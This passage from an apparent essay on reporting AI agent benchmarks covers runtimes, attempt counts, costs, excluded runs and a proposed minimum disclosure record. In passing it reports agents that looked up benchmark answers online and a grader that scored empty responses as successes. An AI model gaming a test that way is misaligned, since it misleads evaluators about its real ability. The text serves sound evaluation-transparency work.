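The audit counts limits on steps, tokens or time as one of five parts of the harness field and doesn't score them separately, so the scores don't show how many papers stated a limit. No agent paper received full marks for this field because none identified its software environment by a digest, a code computed from the exact contents. The AgentBench paper, for example, scores 0.5 even though it gives the maximum number of turns for its environments, from 8 to 35.

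Some of the scores are also inconsistent. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both state the sampling method and the number of passes but omit the software that served the open models. SWE-bench received 0.5 for inference settings because of that omission, but AgentBench received 1. On cost, SWE-bench received 0 because it reported only training compute, while MBPP, an older set of programming problems, received 1 for reporting training compute and carbon emissions. If MBPP had received 0, the older benchmarks would average 0.25 on cost and 0.59 overall.

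The harness field slightly raises the agent papers' average, because these papers average only 0.36 on the other four fields. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it lowers the average.

The finding on cost is the clearest, but it rests on only six of the eight papers, and one of those six, AgentBench, gives rough numbers of model calls. One auditor scored everything in a single pass. The text of the other two papers, OSWorld and MLE-bench, failed to load, so the auditor used their abstracts and repository notes, and the full papers may well give costs. Later papers that report new scores on these benchmarks may also disclose more, but the audit didn't cover them.

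Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist after studying 17 benchmarks, then applied it to ten of them. Seven had flaws in how they graded results, seven had flaws in the tasks themselves, and all ten had limitations in how they reported results. The reporting part of the checklist covers more than runtimes and attempt counts, so the last figure doesn't show how many of the ten left those out.

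Two items on the checklist affect how evaluators count attempts. Evaluators should clear all leftover data before each new task, so that one attempt can't help the next. If an outside service fails during the test, they should detect the failure, stop the evaluation and tell users. Stopping the evaluation is stricter than rerunning the interrupted tasks, and it avoids the bias towards short runs that selective reruns can cause. But this rule would be hard to follow in an evaluation that takes weeks, because some interruption is almost certain.

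Runtimes can also help expose a faulty test. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses would score 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, because some of the tasks are impossible and the grader counts doing nothing as a success. Readers would have seen that something was wrong if a runtime of a few seconds had been reported beside the success rate, which looks respectable on its own.

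### What existing rules ask for

Several groups already publish more than those papers did, or have proposed rules for doing so.

| | Time | Attempts | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template | Wall-clock seconds, step limit | Passes per task | Tokens, dollars, source of prices |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Collected, with a warning about accuracy | Logs of all runs | Tokens and dollars |
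| First Proof, second batch | 24-hour limit | One shot | Logged tokens, with no cap |
| First Proof, community experiment | Not requested | Complete transcript | Number or cost of tokens |
| McFadyen and colleagues' recommendations | Scores across a range of budgets | Rules for resubmission and parallel attempts | Tokens |

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks. They completed 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or less than $2 per run, and published all the logs. Their harness automatically records token use and cost in dollars, which matters because agents with similar scores can differ widely in cost. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $171 and another $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

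The logs also let other people find problems that the success rates don't show. In three of the benchmarks, roughly 40% of failed tasks involved at least one obstacle outside the agent's control, such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

In First Proof's February round, OpenAI and others ran their own systems. The organisers then changed the rules, and *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test they ran themselves. Each system received ten unpublished problems and had to return its solutions within 24 hours, without further interaction. It had to log its tokens, and its developers had to let First Proof publish the output, logs and code. At least two experts graded each solution without knowing which system had written it.

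| System | Reported wall-clock time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | 22.9 h | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 23.1 h | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5.8 h | $117 |
| Momus | 7.8 h | $1,014 |

The times for ChatGPT and Momus measure different things. Momus worked on all ten problems at once, and 7.8 hours is the time from start to finish. For ChatGPT, the organisers added up the separate times for nine problems to get 5.8 hours, an average of 39 minutes each. If those nine had also run at once, the test would have taken only as long as the slowest problem, which is somewhere between 39 minutes and 5.8 hours. Abouzaid and colleagues explain the difference in a footnote. Without it, a reader would probably conclude that the two systems took about the same time.

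The tenth time is missing because ChatGPT answered problem 6 on a separate retry, and nobody recorded how long it took. A technical fault left ProofCouncil without a solution to the same problem. The developers of Momus reported that timeouts or a similar fault had corrupted at least four of its calls, but the referees still graded its output. There may be good reasons for treating the three cases differently, but the published eligibility rules don't specify when a failed run may be repeated. With ten problems, one extra solution adds ten percentage points to a score.

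For a later community experiment, the organisers asked participants for a complete transcript showing all human involvement, and a record of resources used, such as the number or cost of tokens. This information would answer many of the questions about OpenAI's earlier submissions, but the organisers didn't ask for elapsed time. It also isn't clear whether the transcript has to include earlier attempts, so a participant could try a problem eight times and submit only the conversation that worked.

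First Proof results aren't all comparable either, even though the tests are run independently. In the third batch, the organisers again set a 24-hour, one-shot limit, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports seven correct solutions for GPT-6 Astra and nine for ProofCouncil. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling these results with the second batch because the problems and scoring rules had changed. It also notes that the four systems in the second batch solved seven of the ten problems between them, which is not a 70% score for any one system. The combined result is closer to a best-of-four, with a different system making each attempt.

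McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish a curve of scores against compute, and to compare generations of models over the same range of budgets. But a curve shows little about discarded runs. In their own experiments, they set a 90-minute timeout for each call to a model and reran every run that hit it, so none of these timeouts appear in the final data. If one model tends to reason for longer than 90 minutes on the hardest tasks, this rule gives it extra attempts on those tasks. Readers need the number of reruns for each model to judge whether this happened.

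### What the cost figure includes

Evaluators calculate dollar costs in different ways, so reported amounts may not be comparable. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 in a standard harness and 99.9% for $19,000 in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The higher score cost less, so reporting the cost is no substitute for describing the harness. Both amounts are totals, so readers have to look up the number of tasks to calculate the cost per task.

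*A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) lists three ways developers report cost on PutnamBench, a set of 672 competition problems that systems must prove in Lean: the total for the whole campaign, the cost per problem in the benchmark, and the cost per solved problem. One system solved 88.8% of the problems for $985.67, which is $1.47 per problem in the benchmark and about $1.65 per solved problem. At a success rate of 10%, the cost per solved problem would be ten times the cost per problem in the benchmark.

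In the same paper, the researchers ran GPT-5.5 eight times on each of the two problems left unsolved after their main campaign. It solved one problem in seven of the eight runs and the other in only one. These extra runs cost $5,839, almost half of the roughly $12,000 spent on all 672 problems, and brought the average to $17.86 per problem. "All 672 solved at $17.86 each" would be correct, but it would lead readers to expect the next problem to cost about $18.

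### A minimum record

Each of these rules omits something that affects a comparison. The record below combines them and adds the items that the experiments and published cases show are missing.

| Field | Error that it prevents | Existing rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact time instruction | Reading a request for eight hours as eight hours of work | None |
| Enforced limits | Mistaking a cut-off for a lack of ability | Moghadasi and Ghaderi; McFadyen and colleagues |
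| All wall-clock runtimes, and what the clock includes | Taking one fast run as typical, or comparing different clocks | A single total, in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template |
| Number of parallel agents | Reading 64 agent-hours as one hour of work | None |
| Tokens and cost, with prices and date | Crediting the model with gains that came from spending | Moghadasi and Ghaderi; Kapoor and colleagues; Abouzaid and colleagues |
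| Stop reason for every run | Overlooking early stops and cut-offs | Failed runs only, in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template |
| Runs started, excluded and rerun, with the rule and when evaluators set it | Hiding failures among discarded runs | Completion rate only, from Khanal and colleagues |
| How evaluators chose the reported answer | Comparing the best of ten attempts with a single one | Moghadasi and Ghaderi |
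| Problems tried | Mistaking a list of successes for the whole test | Benchmark tasks only, in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template |
| Human intervention | Crediting the agent with a person's hints or choices | Abouzaid and colleagues |

A report has to quote the time instruction word for word. Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept either the full system prompt or a hash, a short code that changes if the text changes. A hash can later prove which prompt an evaluator used, but readers can't tell from it whether the prompt specified eight hours of work. The wording can matter even when it contains no number. In First Proof, ChatGPT's prompt included the instructions to "work very hard" and "not return until a complete proof is achieved". OpenAI's prompt for the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture was similar but also specified eight hours. Running both prompts on the same problems would show whether specifying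 eight hours had any effect.

A single runtime isn't enough, because a developer can choose to report only its fastest run. Hardware benchmarks have dealt with this problem for years. MLPerf Training, which measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality, requires companies to make several timed runs, drop the fastest and slowest, and report the average of the rest. For agents, it is better to publish every runtime and mark which runs succeeded. The slowest runs are often the ones cut off by a limit, so dropping them would understate the limit's effect.

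Attempt counts matter as much for ordinary benchmark scores as for famous conjectures. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) tests models on 398 research-level proofs in theoretical computer science and reports scores for one run and for ten runs.

| | One run | Any of ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 5.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 3.3% | 7.0% |

Sol is clearly ahead in both columns. But if GPT-5.5's developers had published only 7.0% and Sol's only 5.8%, which come from different columns, the older model would have looked better. By the formula for the effective number of attempts, Sol's ten runs were equivalent to about 2.5 independent attempts at tasks of equal difficulty, so even a reader who suspected repeated attempts would have guessed too few.

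A comparable report would state how many runs the evaluator started, excluded and counted (120, 15 and 105, for example), so that readers can check the sum and ask about the exclusions. *AgentTime* gave the numbers of runs started and counted but did not explain most of the difference. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template has fields for the number of passes and the types of failure but none for excluded runs, so an evaluator could complete it without disclosing that half of the attempts were discarded.

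Their small patches for two open-source harnesses write the record at the end of each run, so a run that crashes may leave no record. It would be safer to create the entry when the run starts and add the stop reason when it ends, so that a crashed run still leaves an unfinished entry.

The record should include the date of each exclusion rule as well as its wording. If the evaluators changed a rule during the evaluation, they can report the results under both versions.

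The last field covers hints and any human selection of answers. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* discloses that staff chose some answers from "a few attempts". A specific count, such as "three attempts on problems 2, 5 and 7", would have let readers adjust for the selection.

### Two results in this format

The information disclosed about *Morpheus.AI* and about the cycle double cover proof differs in the fields on time and attempts. A dash marks information that the developers did not disclose.

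| | *Morpheus.AI* | Cycle double cover proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time instruction and limit | Four-hour limit, with the remaining time visible to the agent | At least eight hours requested; limit: — |
| Wall-clock runtime | Median 70 min with Sol, 44 min with Luna | Just under an hour for the successful run |
| What the clock includes | Everything from the start of the agent's process, including simulations | — |
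| Agents | One per run | Up to 64 at a time |
| Stop reasons | Four runs of 600 reached the limit | The model returned a proof |
| Runs counted | 225 with Sol, 375 with Luna | 1 |
| Runs excluded or rerun | — | — |
| Rule for reruns | Infrastructure failures only, set in advance | — |
| How the result was chosen | Average over the counted runs | — |
| Problems tried | 15 papers | — |

The *Morpheus.AI* entry omits only the number of reruns, and the short runtimes suggest that adding it would change little. The other numbers are consistent. With 15 papers and five sets of tools, the 225 runs with Sol are three attempts per combination, and the 375 with Luna are five. Someone testing another model can copy this design and compare the averages directly.

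For the mathematical proof, the two most important missing numbers are how many runs OpenAI made on the conjecture and how many other problems it tried with a similar prompt. It would also help to know when timing ended, because OpenAI used a second model to write up the proof, and "just under an hour" may or may not include that work.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Keeping the record takes little work. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's patches are about 30 lines long, and a harness that enforces a time limit already has to track when each run started. Repeating the runs is expensive. The four systems in First Proof's second batch cost about $9,100 to run, so a second attempt at every problem would have roughly doubled that. It would also have doubled the work for the 30 experts who read the solutions, whose time is harder to obtain than tokens. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out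 of one benchmark because they expected the test to cost about $20,000.

None of this justifies omitting the number of attempts. If an evaluator can run each task only once, "one run" is a complete answer. Curves don't always need extra runs either, as McFadyen and colleagues showed. UK AISI is also working on ways to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs, and on "minimum informative budgets", above which a model stops reaching harder tasks. If these methods work, evaluators will know when a larger budget is worthwhile.

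Companies have a better case for keeping some details secret. Full transcripts can reveal how a harness works, and token counts may help outsiders estimate what a model costs to run. Publishing transcripts can also spoil a test by making its answers available to agents. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents looked up the answers to a benchmark online instead of working them out. First Proof could publish everything because it uses each set of problems only once, but that isn't possible for a benchmark that other people will reuse.

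Developers can publish the number of runs, the time limit and the stop reasons without giving away trade secrets, because a competitor couldn't learn from them how a model works. OpenAI published the whole prompt for the cycle double cover proof, including how the lead agent should organise the others, and that prompt would be far more useful to a competitor than the number of runs. The likelier reason for leaving out failures is that they make a result less impressive, which is understandable in an announcement.

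Runtimes depend on the service as well as the agent. Kapoor and colleagues ran hundreds of virtual machines at once and warn that rate limits may have slowed their agents, so their times may not represent normal use. An evaluator can address this by timing a small sample of runs one at a time and reporting the provider, the date and the number of simultaneous runs. Reporting token counts also helps, because if two runs write the same number of tokens but one takes twice as long, the difference probably comes from the service or from waiting for tools.

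The objection is also weaker when the harness enforces a clock-time limit, because a slow service can then turn a success into a timeout. Serving speed has therefore already affected the score, and readers can't see that effect if the paper omits runtimes.

Outsiders usually can't check the counts, which is the hardest of these problems to solve. A developer could start 50 runs, report five and delete the rest. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements in the papers they audited, and they gave zeros only for omissions. But they read only the papers and repositories and didn't compare them with logs, so their audit was unlikely to catch a false count.

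The most reliable solution is for someone other than the developer to run the test. Abouzaid and colleagues did this on their own cloud account and describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed". This approach works only for systems the developer is willing to hand over or open to outside access, which excludes most unreleased models. First Proof accepted only publicly available systems.

A developer testing an unreleased model can still make a false count easier to detect. It could register each run with an outside organisation before the run starts, number the runs consecutively, and report afterwards why each one stopped. A gap in the numbers or an entry without a result would then be visible, but runs the developer never registered would not. When the developer uses another company's model, bills offer a partial check because the tokens billed must cover all the runs. They don't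 help when a company runs its own model on its own computers.

Even an unverified count is more useful than none, because an employee, an auditor or a later leak can contradict a specific claim such as "We made seven runs." A report that mentions only the successful run makes no claim about the others. Readers can also compare the count with later experience. If a developer reports five successes in seven runs and customers then succeed once in 50 attempts at similar problems, either the count or the comparison is wrong, and the developer has a specific discrepancy to explain.
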